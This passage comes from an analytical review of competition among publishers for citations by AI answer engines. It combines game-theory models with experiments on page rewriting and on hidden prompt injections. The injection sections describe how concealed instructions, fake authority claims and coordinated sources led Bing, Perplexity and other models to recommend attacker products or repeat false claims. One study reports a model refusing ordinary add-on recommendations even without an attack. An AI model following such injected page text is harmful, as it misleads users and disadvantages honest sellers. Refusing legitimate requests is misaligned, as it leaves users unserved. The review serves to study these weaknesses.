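The cycle depends on drift being expensive. If drift cost only 0.4 times the squared distance, both shops would move all the way to 1 and stay there, each earning 0.1 instead of the initial 0.5. Users would get the ideal page, but the shops would together spend four-fifths of the prize competing to provide it.

Instability under relevance ranking also depends on publishers being able to outdo each other by small amounts. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, 2018) studies authors who choose from a finite list of topics and whose quality on each topic is fixed. It proves that under relevance ranking, authors who keep making profitable switches always reach a pure equilibrium, while some other ranking rules can keep them switching forever. The best author on the most popular topic has no reason to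 leave it, and no one else can become slightly better. GEO seems closer to the continuous model, because publishers can keep adjusting the same page.

### Smoother rules and potential games

One way to prove that publishers will settle is to show that they are playing a potential game. In such a game, a single function of everyone's pages, called the potential, rises by exactly as much as a publisher gains when it alone edits its page. If publishers edit only when they gain at least a small fixed amount, each edit raises the potential by at least that amount. The potential has a ceiling, so the edits must stop. The winner-takes-all race cannot be a potential game, because the shops can return to an earlier pair of pages through a series of edits that each brought a gain.

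Madmon and colleagues compare winner-takes-all with two rules that split the prize among pages. One of them, softmax, gives page i a share proportional to exp(−s·dᵢ), where dᵢ is the page's squared distance from the ideal answer and s sets how strongly the rule favours the closest page. As s grows, softmax approaches winner-takes-all. Softmax does not produce a potential game, and they found a cycle at s = 5, but every softmax simulation they ran settled.

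The linear rule starts from equal shares and adjusts each one by how much closer the page is than its rivals:

shareᵢ = 1/n + a × (average distance of the other pages − dᵢ),

where n is the number of publishers and a can be at most 1/n, since otherwise some shares could be negative. This rule always produces a potential game. With the largest permitted a and a drift cost of λ times the squared distance, each publisher's best page lies 1/(1 + λn) of the way from its original to the answer, whatever the others do.

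The rules lead to quite different outcomes when applied to North and South with λ = 0.8. Relevance here is 1 minus the squared distance between the answer and the page the user reads.

| Rule | Where the pages end up | Publishers' joint return | Relevance for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shop edits | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Softmax, s = 1 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Linear | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Winner-takes-all | They cycle | 0.44 on average | 0.74 on average |
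| Softmax, s = 5 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.85 |

With much smaller steps, the winner-takes-all averages would be about 0.47 and 0.67. With either step size, the linear rule is stable but gives users less relevant pages than the unstable winner-takes-all rule.

The linear rule also puts the shops in a prisoner's dilemma. A shop that edits alone earns 0.69 and leaves its rival with 0.19. If both edit, each earns 0.38, less than the 0.50 each earns if neither does. This outcome is stable only in the sense that no publisher wants to make another edit. The publishers together earn less than before, while users get better pages.

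The guarantee is less useful in large markets. Because a can't exceed 1/n, the reward for being relevant shrinks as publishers join. With 100 publishers and the same drift cost, each would move only about 1.2% of the way towards the answer. They would settle, but mainly because the engine would barely reward them for changing what they write. Madmon and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the rule for niche subjects with few publishers.

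### When the answer depends on the pages

The ideal answer in these models stays put, but an answer engine writes its answer partly from the pages that are competing to be cited. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, add this feature. Their engine finds the k pages closest to the question and averages their positions. It then mixes that average with what its language model already believes:

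answer = w × (average of the k pages) + (1 − w) × (the model's own knowledge).

The engine divides attribution among the publishers according to how close each page is to this answer, rather than to the question. Attribution adds up to 1, as visibility shares do, and a publisher's return is its attribution minus a penalty for drifting from its original page. If w = 0 and the model gives the right answer, the target is fixed again and the game is the same one North and South played.

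When w is above zero, a publisher can pull the answer towards its own page. Dekel and colleagues construct a winner-takes-all case with three publishers, in which the answer is the average of their pages. If the pages start at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the publisher at 0.5 moves to 0.65, halfway between the other two. The average is now also 0.65, so its page matches the answer and takes all the attribution. The publisher at 0.6 then moves to 0.675, halfway between its rivals, and takes all the attribution in turn. This can go on forever. The pages become nearly identical, so the text users read barely changes, but the income keeps moving from one publisher to another.

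The question doesn't affect who wins that race, because the most typical page wins. The linear rule has a similar tendency. If the engine uses every page, the game has a potential that pulls each publisher towards the language model's own knowledge, the other publishers' pages and its own original page. The pull towards the model's knowledge is proportional to 1 − w, so it vanishes when the answer comes entirely from the pages, and nothing then rewards a publisher for moving closer to the question. An engine that relies heavily on its sources may therefore encourage publishers to agree with one another, whether or not they are right.

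When the engine uses only some of the pages, even the linear rule no longer guarantees stability. A small edit can replace one selected page with another and abruptly change the answer. Dekel and colleagues give an example with three publishers and two selected pages, in which eight profitable edits return all the publishers to where they started. Real answer engines use a few pages out of a huge number, so the stable case fits a specialist subject with a handful of sources better than it fits the open web.

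### Stable is not the same as better

Dekel and colleagues then simulated five publishers in a two-dimensional space, with 500 runs for each setting and up to 1,000 rounds per run. In each round, one publisher that could gain from an edit made the edit that helped it most. Under winner-takes-all, the publishers almost never settled. Under the linear rule and softmax with s = 1, they always settled when the engine used all five pages, and settled less often the fewer pages it used.

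Publishers did best under softmax and worst under winner-takes-all, which made them change their original pages the most. Users, however, got the most relevant answers and sources under winner-takes-all, despite its instability, as long as the answer drew partly on the model's own knowledge. When the answer came only from the five pages, winner-takes-all produced less relevant answers than the other two rules.

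The best rule therefore depends on how much weight the designer gives publishers' returns. Winner-takes-all did best when they got little weight, softmax when they got a lot, and the linear rule when the weighting was more even. In runs with two to ten publishers, answers became more relevant as the number of publishers rose, though publishers' joint return under winner-takes-all fell until there were about five.

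These results seem to conflict with the earlier ones, since Madmon and colleagues argue that instability harms users in the long run. In their simulations, users under winner-takes-all repeatedly got almost perfect pages and then lost them when the publishers withdrew. Softmax with s = 5 or s = 10 always settled and served users better. But Dekel and colleagues tested softmax only up to s = 2, which gives publishers a weaker reason to be relevant. At least part of the apparent benefit of instability may come from comparing a very demanding rule with mild ones. In the example with North and South, users are likewise better off under a sharper softmax than under the winner-takes-all cycle.

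Some other findings follow largely from how the simulations were set up. Answers became less relevant as the pages' weight w rose, but the simulations centred the language model's knowledge on the question and scattered the original pages at random. An engine whose model had little information about a new product would presumably gain from reading pages about it. The differences between rules also shrank as Dekel and colleagues added dimensions, and real text representations have hundreds.

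These models also assume that publishers know a great deal about the engine. In *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026), which extends the approach to rankings that deliberately cover several aspects of a query, publishers know how the engine represents text, measures similarity and ranks pages. The paper compares this to the full access that attackers have in some security research. Actual publishers know far less. They might stop editing sooner because they can't find the next profitable edit, or they might keep changing pages they could no longer improve.

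The most serious limitation is that the models assume users benefit from any page close to the question or the answer. An invented statistic that makes a projector page resemble the ideal answer would count as an improvement. The models can therefore show that a selection rule rewards imitation or leaves publishers in a costly race, but they cannot measure the harm from false claims. They also hold the rule fixed during the race, whereas in leader-follower models the engine changes its rule to anticipate what publishers will do.

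### Effort and the supply of original work

A page can be relevant without containing anything new, and these publishers cannot save money by testing fewer projectors. In *Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) model creators who choose how much effort to put into a page. More effort makes a user who looks at the page more likely to click on it. The engine ranks pages by effort, and users look more often at pages in higher positions. Creators earn money from each click, but each additional unit of effort costs them more than the last.

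An AI overview takes attention away from the pages below it. If we ignore the contest for rank and assume that effort x costs x² and earns x times the probability that users look at the page, the most profitable effort is half that probability. Wu and colleagues estimate the probability for the top result at 0.99 without an overview and 0.76 with an overview that cites nothing. The most profitable effort for the page's creator would therefore fall from about 0.50 to 0.38, and the creator's profit by about two-fifths.

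Those probabilities come from an experiment in which 50 people completed 24 search tasks on a simulated search engine. The probabilities for all ten results add up to the number of pages a user would be expected to look at, which was 4.66 without an overview and 3.10 with one. When the overview cited four pages, the number was 3.82, including looks at the cited links. Everyone saw the three designs in the same order, so fatigue or practice could account for some of the difference. Agarwal and Sen's randomized experiment also found that overviews reduced clicks, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

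Wu and colleagues put the estimates into a model with ten creators, seven of whom can produce good pages more easily than the other three. The overview's quality rises with the creators' average effort, because it summarizes their work. A good enough overview can make users better off before creators react, but once creators adjusted their effort, users' total benefit was lower in every setting tested than it would have been without an overview. The engine's long-term profit fell too, because the model ties the engine's revenue to that benefit.

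Citations and payments can restore some of the incentive. When creators have similar costs, the best payment scheme generally pays every rank the same rate per unit of effort, except the last, which gets nothing. Wu and colleagues propose spreading citations in a similar way, so that every page except the last gains the same amount of expected attention. In most settings, engines that used both measures made more profit than they would have without an overview. The exceptions were mainly engines that earned little from each satisfied user and so could not afford to pay much. Payments helped most where good pages were expensive to make, as with specialist or academic subjects.

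In Wu and colleagues' model, all creators are honest and the engine measures their effort perfectly, so the decline it predicts involves no manipulation. Manipulation could worsen that decline by letting a page take a high position without the work that is supposed to earn it. It could also undermine the remedy, since rewarding measured quality gives publishers another reason to fake it. The model compares equilibria while holding fixed the number of creators and the attention each position receives. It can produce worse answers for users, but it has no mechanism by which those answers drive out more creators and so lead to collapse.

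Creators may also put in less effort because they can rely on one another's work. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies creators whose work improves other people's pages when language models recombine it. This raises quality directly, but it also lets each creator do less. The paper shows that standard contests for rewards can be unstable in this setting, and proposes alternatives that guarantee an equilibrium at least as good for every creator as any other equilibrium.

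Publishers who keep working may aim at a narrower audience. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*, model producers who divide limited space between information useful to everyone, such as a product's durability, and information that matters to particular tastes, such as its design. In their model, an unreliable AI source has no effect on the market, and a moderately reliable one only forces producers to lower their prices. A source reliable enough to attract readers draws away those least attached to any one producer. Producers then have less reason to supply broadly useful facts and devote more space to what their remaining readers like. The effect is weaker when more producers compete.

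If the AI source learns from the producers' own pages, they have a further reason to withhold those facts, because publishing them improves the AI they compete with. Liu and Zhu find that this can happen even before any reader has switched, provided the AI is good enough to hold down prices. These producers specialize because they depend on a loyal audience, unlike the publishers in Dekel and colleagues' model, whose content becomes more alike because they depend on attribution. A site that depends on subscriptions could therefore respond to answer engines by publishing fewer of the general facts that the engines need, while sites that depend on citations repeat facts already in circulation.

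## Experiments with hidden instructions on live answer engines

Hu's model assumes that an attack wins business for the attacker and that simultaneous attacks destroy some of that business. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, by Nestaas and colleagues at ETH Zurich, had already reported tests of both assumptions on commercial products in early 2024. The results are now out of date, because Microsoft changed Bing after the researchers told the affected companies in March 2024, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. The experiment still matters because the researchers varied how many rivals attacked at once, which the later retests on newer models did not.

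### What a lone attacker gains

The researchers put 50 pages about made-up cameras, books and news stories on their lab's own domain. To some pages they added a hidden instruction, such as a line of tiny white text. They then asked Bing Copilot or Perplexity to look up certain products and recommend one. A product's recommendation rate is the fraction of answers that recommend it. Unlike visibility shares, these rates need not add up to 100%, because one answer can recommend several products or none.

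In the simplest test, Bing recommended both of two comparable cameras every time when there was no attack. When one camera's page contained a hidden instruction, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Bing had already been recommending the promoted camera every time, so its whole advantage came from its rival's recommendation rate falling to 40% or less.

Invented cameras could also compete with real ones. Bing recommended cameras from established brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm 57.9% of the time. It recommended fictitious cameras 34.0% of the time without hidden instructions and 59.4% with them. This may not be a before-and-after comparison, because the brands' rate is the same in both conditions and, according to an appendix, the numbers come from searches in which fictitious cameras with and without instructions appeared side by side. The 34.0% is therefore probably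 the rate for cameras competing against others with hidden instructions, which may have lowered it and widened the gap.

The same approach worked on plugins, outside services that a chatbot can use to answer a request. A manipulated description made one news plugin up to 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as its competitors, and in some cases raised its selection rate from 0% to over 90%.

The instruction can be on a different page from the one it promotes. Such indirect attacks succeeded much less often on Bing than direct ones, but in 80% of the successful cases the answer didn't mention the page that contained the instruction. A shop that lost its place in the answer and checked the promoted page would find nothing wrong there, which makes the retaliation in Hu's model harder to carry out.

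Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, measured the gain across many more products, all of them real. They collected manufacturers' pages for eight brands in each of 50 product categories. A language model received all eight pages from a category in random order and had to discuss every product. The first product it mentioned scored 8 and the last scored 1. In each category, the researchers chose the product with the lowest average score and had a second language model write an injection for its page. That model wrote several versions, tested each on two answers, and revised the best ones until the product's average score passed 7 or the search ran out of rounds.

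| Model making the recommendation | Average gain in score | Gain as a share of the distance to the top |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% |
| Sonar Large Online | 2.89 | 54% |

Sonar Large Online was Perplexity's own model with web access, which made it the closest of the five to a live answer engine. The researchers put altered copies of the pages online and gave Sonar their addresses. They reused the injections that had worked on GPT-4 Turbo, repeating each one 15 times in the page. A publisher could therefore prepare an attack on one model and use it on another.

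GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary rankings depended mostly on product names and very little on what the pages contained, but instructions injected into those pages moved products by five places on average. On such an engine, a manufacturer would gain much more by adding an instruction than by writing a more informative page, which would help little. The test shows only this incentive for individual manufacturers. Every answer had to cover all eight products, so the model could not leave products out or decline to recommend any, and each place one product gained was lost by others.

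### Persuasion without instructions

A publisher can sometimes get the same effect without giving the model an order. Nestaas and colleagues found that in some cases, addressing the engine by name and praising the product was enough. When the page's text closely matched the user's request, the promoted camera was the only one in the answer 36% of the time, compared with 0–9% otherwise.

Plugins were harder to promote this way. Ordinary praise in a plugin's description made no difference, but extreme accusations against its competitors did. The researchers count this as manipulation without an explicit instruction, although their printed example also includes an instruction about which plugin to use. In practice the two methods overlap, and a filter that looks only for commands would miss some effective manipulation.

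### When rivals attack too

The ETH researchers tested the dilemma by having four invented products compete, cameras on Bing and books on Perplexity, and putting instructions on anywhere from none to all four of the pages. They concluded that the products face a prisoner's dilemma with several players, in which an attacker does better than its competitors however many of them attack, but all products lose as attacks spread.

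Their charts mostly support this, with one exception. Each chart shows four numbers that the paper does not define. They make sense if each is the change in a product's own recommendation rate when it starts attacking, given the number of rivals already attacking. They can't be successive changes in a single rate, because the rate for Claude 3 Opus would then have to go above 100% or below zero. The table gives them in percentage points.

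| Engine | No rival attacking | One rival attacking | Two rivals attacking | Three rivals attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | 0 | +32 | +28 | −16 |
| Perplexity, default model | 0 | +26 | +41 | −5 |
| Perplexity with Mistral Large | +18 | +29 | +28 | −32 |
| Perplexity with Claude 3 Opus | −5 | +17 | −7 | −99 |

On Bing, the first attack doesn't change the recommendation rate of the camera it promotes, probably because Bing was already recommending every camera. The attacker benefits because the other cameras drop out of some answers. A second attack can then raise another camera's rate by 32 points. Since no rate can exceed 100%, Bing must have been recommending the cameras without attacks in at most 68% of answers after the first attack.

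The exception is the last column, where a product that attacks after its three rivals have done so lowers its own rate on every engine. If publishers cared only about that rate, attacks would stop at three products on the first three engines. With Claude 3 Opus, either no products would attack or only two would. Differences of five or seven points could easily be noise, but a fall of 99 points is too large to be explained that way.

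A shopper usually buys one camera, though, so a publisher may care more about its camera's share of all recommendations than about how often it is recommended. By that measure, attacking helps a publisher on Bing however many others already attack. If some publishers attack and Bing favours their cameras, a publisher that doesn't attack gets less than an equal share. Once it attacks too, its camera is also favoured and gets at least an equal share. The first publisher to attack also gains. If Bing recommends all four cameras when nobody attacks, each has 25% of the recommendations. When one publisher attacks, Bing still recommends its camera 100% of the time but recommends the others 68% of the time or less, so the attacker's share rises to about a third or more.

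This reasoning fails for Claude 3 Opus, because the recommendation rate for each book was 1% or less when all four carried instructions. Nestaas and colleagues report that this model often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several attacks. The 99-point fall also implies a rate of at least 99% for the one clean book when the other three attacked, but that may overstate how often the model recommended it, since the scoring counted citations whenever an answer contained no recognizable recommendation.

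A publisher that expects a refusal has a good reason not to be the last to attack. In Hu's terms, attacks nearly always succeed and β is close to zero, so any positive cost of attacking keeps the game from being a prisoner's dilemma.

The results of the plugin tests also differed by model. With GPT-4 Turbo, attacking always benefited a plugin that offered news from a single organization, but the model chose such plugins less often overall when several attacked. Claude 3 Opus normally picked a neutral plugin that gathered news from many organizations. A single attack could override that choice, but when several plugins attacked, the model went back to the neutral one or picked none, which was better for someone who wanted balanced news.

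### Who bears the loss

The experiment measured a fall in recommendation rates, which is a loss to publishers only if it reduces their sales. If Bing recommends two cameras instead of four and the shopper still buys one, total sales are unchanged and the attacks have only affected which publisher makes the sale. A refusal is more likely to reduce sales, since the shopper may give up or look elsewhere. The incentive to attack is clearest when publishers compete for shares of the recommendations, but their joint loss appears only in the recommendation rates. The experiment involved no shoppers, so it could not show that they buy less when the engine recommends fewer products, which would also be needed to establish a dilemma.

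It shows even less about whether users are worse off. When all the cameras were invented and comparable, none was best, so Bing could not fail to recommend the best one. An answer that recommends all four does little to help somebody choose. A refusal is unhelpful too, but it may be better than advice written by a seller.

The clearest harm to users came from a single attacker, when Bing recommended a nonexistent camera over one from Nikon. Additional attackers also hurt honest sellers. In a variant with real cameras, every product, including those from established brands, was recommended less often when three fictitious cameras carried instructions than when only one did.

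### Whether the pages would reach the model

The lab's invented products had no chance of appearing in an ordinary search, so the queries named each product and usually the lab's domain too, which real shoppers don't do. The results therefore apply to pages that have already reached the model, and getting a page that far may be the hardest part for a new shop.

The researchers dealt with this partly by using two of their own pages that already ranked in the top five results for the lab's name. They put an injection in a footnote on the lab's GitHub page, claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the group, and then asked general questions about the lab. Perplexity's default model repeated the claim in all eight trials in which it read the page, and failed to cite the lab's official site in seven of them. GPT-4o repeated it in all eight and never cited the official site. Claude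 3 Opus repeated it in all seven of its trials but left out the official site in only two. Its answers that did cite the site usually included a warning not to trust it. Bing paraphrased the message in all five trials.

These pages had little competition in searches for the lab's name, unlike a shop trying to rank for "best camera". But when the researchers asked Bing about popular topics from Google Trends, it read at least one page ranked below tenth in about half of the searches. A publisher might therefore not need a high search ranking to attack the answer.

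The pattern in the four-product test also held across changes in the wording of the question, the number of cameras and Bing's answering mode, though some attacks on news searches failed when the wording changed. These checks make it unlikely that the result depended on one unusual query, but they don't show how often such attacks would succeed in an open market.

### Retests on newer models

Plain hidden instructions had become much less effective by 2026, at least in a 13-model test by Chen and colleagues. The test used 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, each paired with a product or service for the attacker to promote. A simulated search engine mixed the attackers' pages into real Google results, always at or near the top, so no attack could fail because its page ranked too low.

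| Manipulation | Average success rate across the 13 models |
|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 0.3% |
| Misleading search snippet above a neutral page | 1.2% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% |
| One page posing as an authority | 14.2% |
| Three sources that appear to agree independently | 24.8% |
| Three sources that cite one another | 37.2% |

The hidden instructions worked in 2 of 572 attempts. With Gemini 3 Flash, they succeeded 2.3% of the time, while false evidence hidden in the same places succeeded 18.2% of the time. The models mostly did not follow instructions from web pages but still used some of the false claims there, so concealment was not the main reason the instructions failed.

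Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) found much higher success rates for persistent attackers in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*. They captured the pages that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 found on the live web, edited one of them, and gave the models the full set in its original order. An attacking model could revise its edit after each answer, up to 20 times. It got its chosen business to first place in 62 of 124 trials, and the successful edits worked again in about 80% of fresh sessions. Ready-made lists and plain claims about rankings generally did better than instructions, though the margin depended on the model.

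The two studies' results differ widely. In the test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed a hidden instruction and endorsed the attacker's product in only 12.5% of all attacks. But their attacks used fixed text and often promoted an unfamiliar brand. Caville and colleagues promoted real businesses that the pages already mentioned, and they let the attacker learn from its failures. A publisher that can keep querying an engine is closer to Caville and colleagues' attacker, provided the engine retrieves its page, but neither study tested retrieval.

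Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are safer. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on language models that sort documents, and found that larger, more capable models were generally more vulnerable. Pfrommer and colleagues also found GPT-4 Turbo easier to manipulate than GPT-3.5 Turbo. But in the 13-model test, attacks succeeded less often against the larger model in every family with more than one size. For example, they succeeded 9.1% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 20.1% of the time against the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A likely explanation is that a model better at following instructions also follows an attacker's instructions better, unless its developer has trained it not to.

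None of these retests had rival publishers attack at the same time. When Chen and colleagues used three sources, all three promoted the same product. With Gemini 3 Flash, attacks using apparently independent sources succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three, while repeating a single source made almost no difference. One publisher with several websites could exploit this, but the experiment didn't test what happens when its competitors do the same for their own products.

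The trade-off between accepting a manipulated recommendation and refusing to give one remains. In a later version of the plugin problem, Chen and colleagues asked two models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, after planting three sources that promoted a nonexistent add-on. GPT-5.4-mini accepted it and supplied the installation command in all ten cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all ten. But Claude also gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases without an attack, and in eight of them it rejected OpenClaw itself or the idea of using one of its add-ons. An engine that refuses this readily avoids recommending attackers' products, but it also fails to recommend honest developers' products and leaves users without an answer.

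## Experiments with rewritten pages as more publishers take part

Publishers that would never hide instructions in a page may still rewrite its visible text. The publishers' dilemma would therefore be much more common if rewriting alone could produce it. Researchers have run experiments on rewriting since 2023, but most change one page and leave competing pages unchanged. A few later experiments increase the share of publishers that rewrite their pages step by step.

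### Where the 40% figure comes from

For each of 1,000 test queries, Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the text of the top five Google results and had it write five answers with citations. They picked one of the five pages at random and had a language model rewrite it by each of nine methods in turn. Before rewriting, the chosen page had an average position-adjusted visibility share of 19.3%, close to the 20% that five equal sources would get. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. Stuffing the page with keywords from the query, an old search-engine trick, lowered it to 17.7%.

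The rise from 19.3% to 27.2% is 7.9 percentage points, or 41% of the starting share, and is the source of the claim that GEO can increase visibility "by up to 40%". Martinez notes that people often repeat the figure as a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. It doesn't mean 40% more visitors, nor does it mean that an engine is 40% more likely to find the page, since the model was given all five pages from the start. Using a fixed pool like this has become the standard way to compare GEO methods, according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). Aggarwal and colleagues also tested Perplexity, where added quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1%, but they uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them either.

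They then rewrote all five pages at once. In the best-known result, from the method that adds references to outside sources, the page Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1%, while the page ranked first lost 30.3%. These percentages are relative to each page's own starting share, which makes the fifth page's gain look larger than it is. The paper does not list the starting shares by rank, but the invented shares below fit the reported changes.

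| Google rank | Share before (invented) | Reported change | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | −30.3% | 31.4% |
| 2 | 21% | +2.5% | 21.5% |
| 3 | 15% | +20.4% | 18.1% |
| 4 | 12% | +15.5% | 13.9% |
| 5 | 7% | +115.1% | 15.1% |

On these numbers, the fifth page gains 8 points, while the first loses nearly 14 but remains well ahead. A plausible reason is that one language model rewrote all five pages using the same instruction, which made them more alike and gave the engine less basis for favouring the first.

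Aggarwal and colleagues see this as good news for small websites, which can't easily match the links and reputation that put large companies at the top of Google. They may be right, but if the first page ranked first because it was the most reliable, moving its share to the fifth page makes the answer worse, and the experiment can't distinguish the two cases. It also doesn't show how the first page would have done if it had been left unchanged while the other four were rewritten, which its publisher would need to know.

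### Smaller gains in later tests

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tested similar methods on more than 1,900 queries in six domains. Three domains covered recommendations of retail products, video games and books, and three covered questions about general web topics, news and debates. They measured how many places rewriting moved a page up in the order of an answer's citations. With GPT-4o mini writing the answers, only three of 54 combinations of method and domain gave a statistically significant improvement. Putting a short summary for language models at the top of the page moved retail products up by 0.36 places and video games by 0.24, and a general polish of retail descriptions moved products up by 0.18. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method helped significantly in any domain, and most methods made products rank lower.

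Results varied a good deal around the average. The summary raised 26.2% of retail products, lowered 12.8% and left 61.0% where they were, so a shop learns very little from trying the method once and seeing its product rise.

When Puerto and colleagues put a retail product first in the list of pages given to the model, the product rose by 2.77 places, nearly eight times the gain from the best rewrite. Publishers can't directly choose that position, so the figure is an upper limit on what conventional search optimization could achieve.

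These results seem to contradict the 2023 experiment, partly because the studies used different measures. A page that an answer cites three times instead of once gains visibility share even if it isn't cited any earlier. Puerto and colleagues also argue that the original position-adjusted scores already implied no general improvement in citation order. This is hard to reconcile with the original table, in which adding quotations raised the score for position alone from 19.3 to 27.3.

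The models have also changed since the original experiment. *Beyond the Vacuum* reran the original methods on the same test queries with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and again measured visibility share. This time, adding quotations raised the share only from 20.0% to 22.0%. Unlike the original experiment, the rerun forbade invented quotations, so some of the earlier gain may have come from them.

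Online shops get similarly small gains from generic rewriting. In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) turned posts from a Reddit forum about durable products into 13,746 detailed shopping requests and matched each with ten Amazon listings. In 2,000 test cases, they rewrote one randomly chosen listing and had five language models rank all ten. When the prompt for the rewrite was only a one-sentence request to make the listing rank higher, GPT-5's rewrites raised listings by an average of 0.56 places, while GPT-4o mini's lowered them by 0.36.

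They also wrote fifteen sets of more specific instructions. With GPT-4.1 as the rewriter, only four matched or beat the one-sentence request. Advertising language lowered a listing by about 1.8 places. Turning the description into a short story, which they included as a deliberately bad idea, lowered it by about 4.4. The largest possible average drop is 4.5 places, because a random listing starts at 5.5 on average and can fall only to tenth.

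Bagga and colleagues then had a language model repeatedly revise each set of instructions based on the rankings that set produced. The advertising instructions gained about 0.2 places, and even the best of the fifteen sets gained only about 0.3. The instructions started out very different, but most converged on the same advice to keep the facts, match the words buyers use, and make the text easy to scan. If sellers who experiment independently all arrive at the same style, none will stand out for long.

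### Falling gains and a constant incentive

Puerto and colleagues tested this by applying the same method to between one and all ten of the competing pages. They used their two best methods and their two most responsive domains, retail and video games. The average gain per adopter was highest, at 0.36 places, when only one page was rewritten. It fell steadily as more pages were rewritten and approached zero when all ten were. They conclude that rewriting is a zero-sum game with congestion, in which early adopters benefit until everyone else catches up.

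The end of that curve follows from arithmetic because ranks, like visibility shares, have a fixed total. The experiment's main finding is that the decline is gradual.

The curve also doesn't show what a publisher most needs to know once rivals have started rewriting, which is how rewriting its own pages compares with leaving them alone. It compares adopters with a world in which nobody rewrites, and the publisher can no longer choose that world.

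*Beyond the Vacuum* makes that comparison. It kept the five-page setting and rewrote none, one, two, three or all four of a page's rivals, using a mixture of methods. One was AutoGEO, from *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), which learns an engine's preferences and rewrites pages to match them. *Beyond the Vacuum* also adds its own method, in which a small language model reads all five pages and picks a combination of up to 15 changes to suit the competition. The shares below are for gpt-oss-120b, and the competitive column averages the five levels of rival rewriting.

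| What the page does | Share with no rivals rewriting | Average share across the five levels | Advantage over an untouched page, no rivals rewriting | Advantage over an untouched page, five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.03% | 17.99% | | |
| Adds quotations | 21.96% | 19.60% | 1.93 | 1.61 |
| Adds statistics | 23.08% | 21.65% | 3.05 | 3.66 |
| Uses AutoGEO | 27.16% | 24.75% | 7.13 | 6.76 |
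| Uses the competitor-aware method | 32.62% | 29.93% | 12.59 | 11.94 |

An untouched page falls from about 20% to an average of about 17.5% when at least one rival rewrites, or about 18% if the average includes the case where no rival does. When all four rivals rewrite, a page that uses only one of the simple methods also falls below the 20% it would have had if nobody had rewritten.

Every publisher's share falls as rivals start rewriting, but the advantage of rewriting over doing nothing hardly changes, and it grows when the rewrite adds statistics. With Llama 3.3 70B as the engine, the untouched page's share fell less, from 20.18% to 19.16%, while the advantage of the competitor-aware method shrank more, from 9.4 to 6.7 points. The remaining advantage is still a strong incentive to rewrite.

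The evidence for this pattern is thin. *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026), which proposes a common standard for evaluating GEO, cites only this study as extending GEO research to competing optimizers. The rivals in the study also followed a script, so they didn't respond when the target page overtook them.

### How a fixed total leads to wasted effort

An example with round numbers, close to those for the simple methods, shows why this matters. Suppose five publishers compete for a question. If only one rewrites its page, it gets a 24% share and the other four get 19% each. If four rewrite, they get 21% each and the fifth gets 16%. If all five rewrite, each gets 20%, the same as if none had. The example assumes that each additional publisher that rewrites takes one percentage point from each of the other four.

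| Pages that rewrite | Share of each page that rewrites | Share of each page that doesn't | Adopters' gain over the original 20% | Gain for the next page to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 20% | | 4 (from 20% to 24%) |
| 1 | 24% | 19% | 4 | 4 (from 19% to 23%) |
| 2 | 23% | 18% | 3 | 4 (from 18% to 22%) |
| 3 | 22% | 17% | 2 | 4 (from 17% to 21%) |
| 4 | 21% | 16% | 1 | 4 (from 16% to 20%) |
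| 5 | 20% | | 0 | |

The fourth column falls to zero, like the curve that Puerto and colleagues found. The last column stays at 4 throughout, so a publisher that stopped using a popular method because the fourth column had reached zero would lose 4 points.

Suppose a point of share is worth 1 and rewriting costs 1. The first publisher to rewrite nets 23 instead of 20. The last hold-out nets 16 and could net 19 by rewriting too. Rewriting is therefore the better choice whatever the others do, but when all five publishers rewrite, their shares return to where they started and each nets 19 instead of 20, a joint loss of 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even if the answers are exactly as good as before.

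Any cost between 0 and 4 gives the same result, and above 4 nobody rewrites. When the cost is just below 4, the publishers together waste almost a fifth of everything they are competing for. They waste little if the method is cheap, and having a language model rewrite a page once may cost only a few cents. They waste more if they have to keep paying for better methods. AutoGEO beats added statistics in the table above, and the competitor-aware method beats AutoGEO, so a publisher that has just caught up with its rivals may soon fall behind again. Puerto and colleagues likewise expect pressure to keep inventing new methods.

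In principle, the threat of retaliation could keep all five publishers from starting. With these numbers, a publisher that started rewriting would gain 3 at once and lose 1 in every later round, so grim trigger would deter them if the discount factor δ were at least three-quarters. But the publishers would have to treat a rival's better-written product page as grounds for retaliation. Ordinary editing looks the same as rewriting for an engine, and most shops edit their pages all the time.

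### The only page left alone

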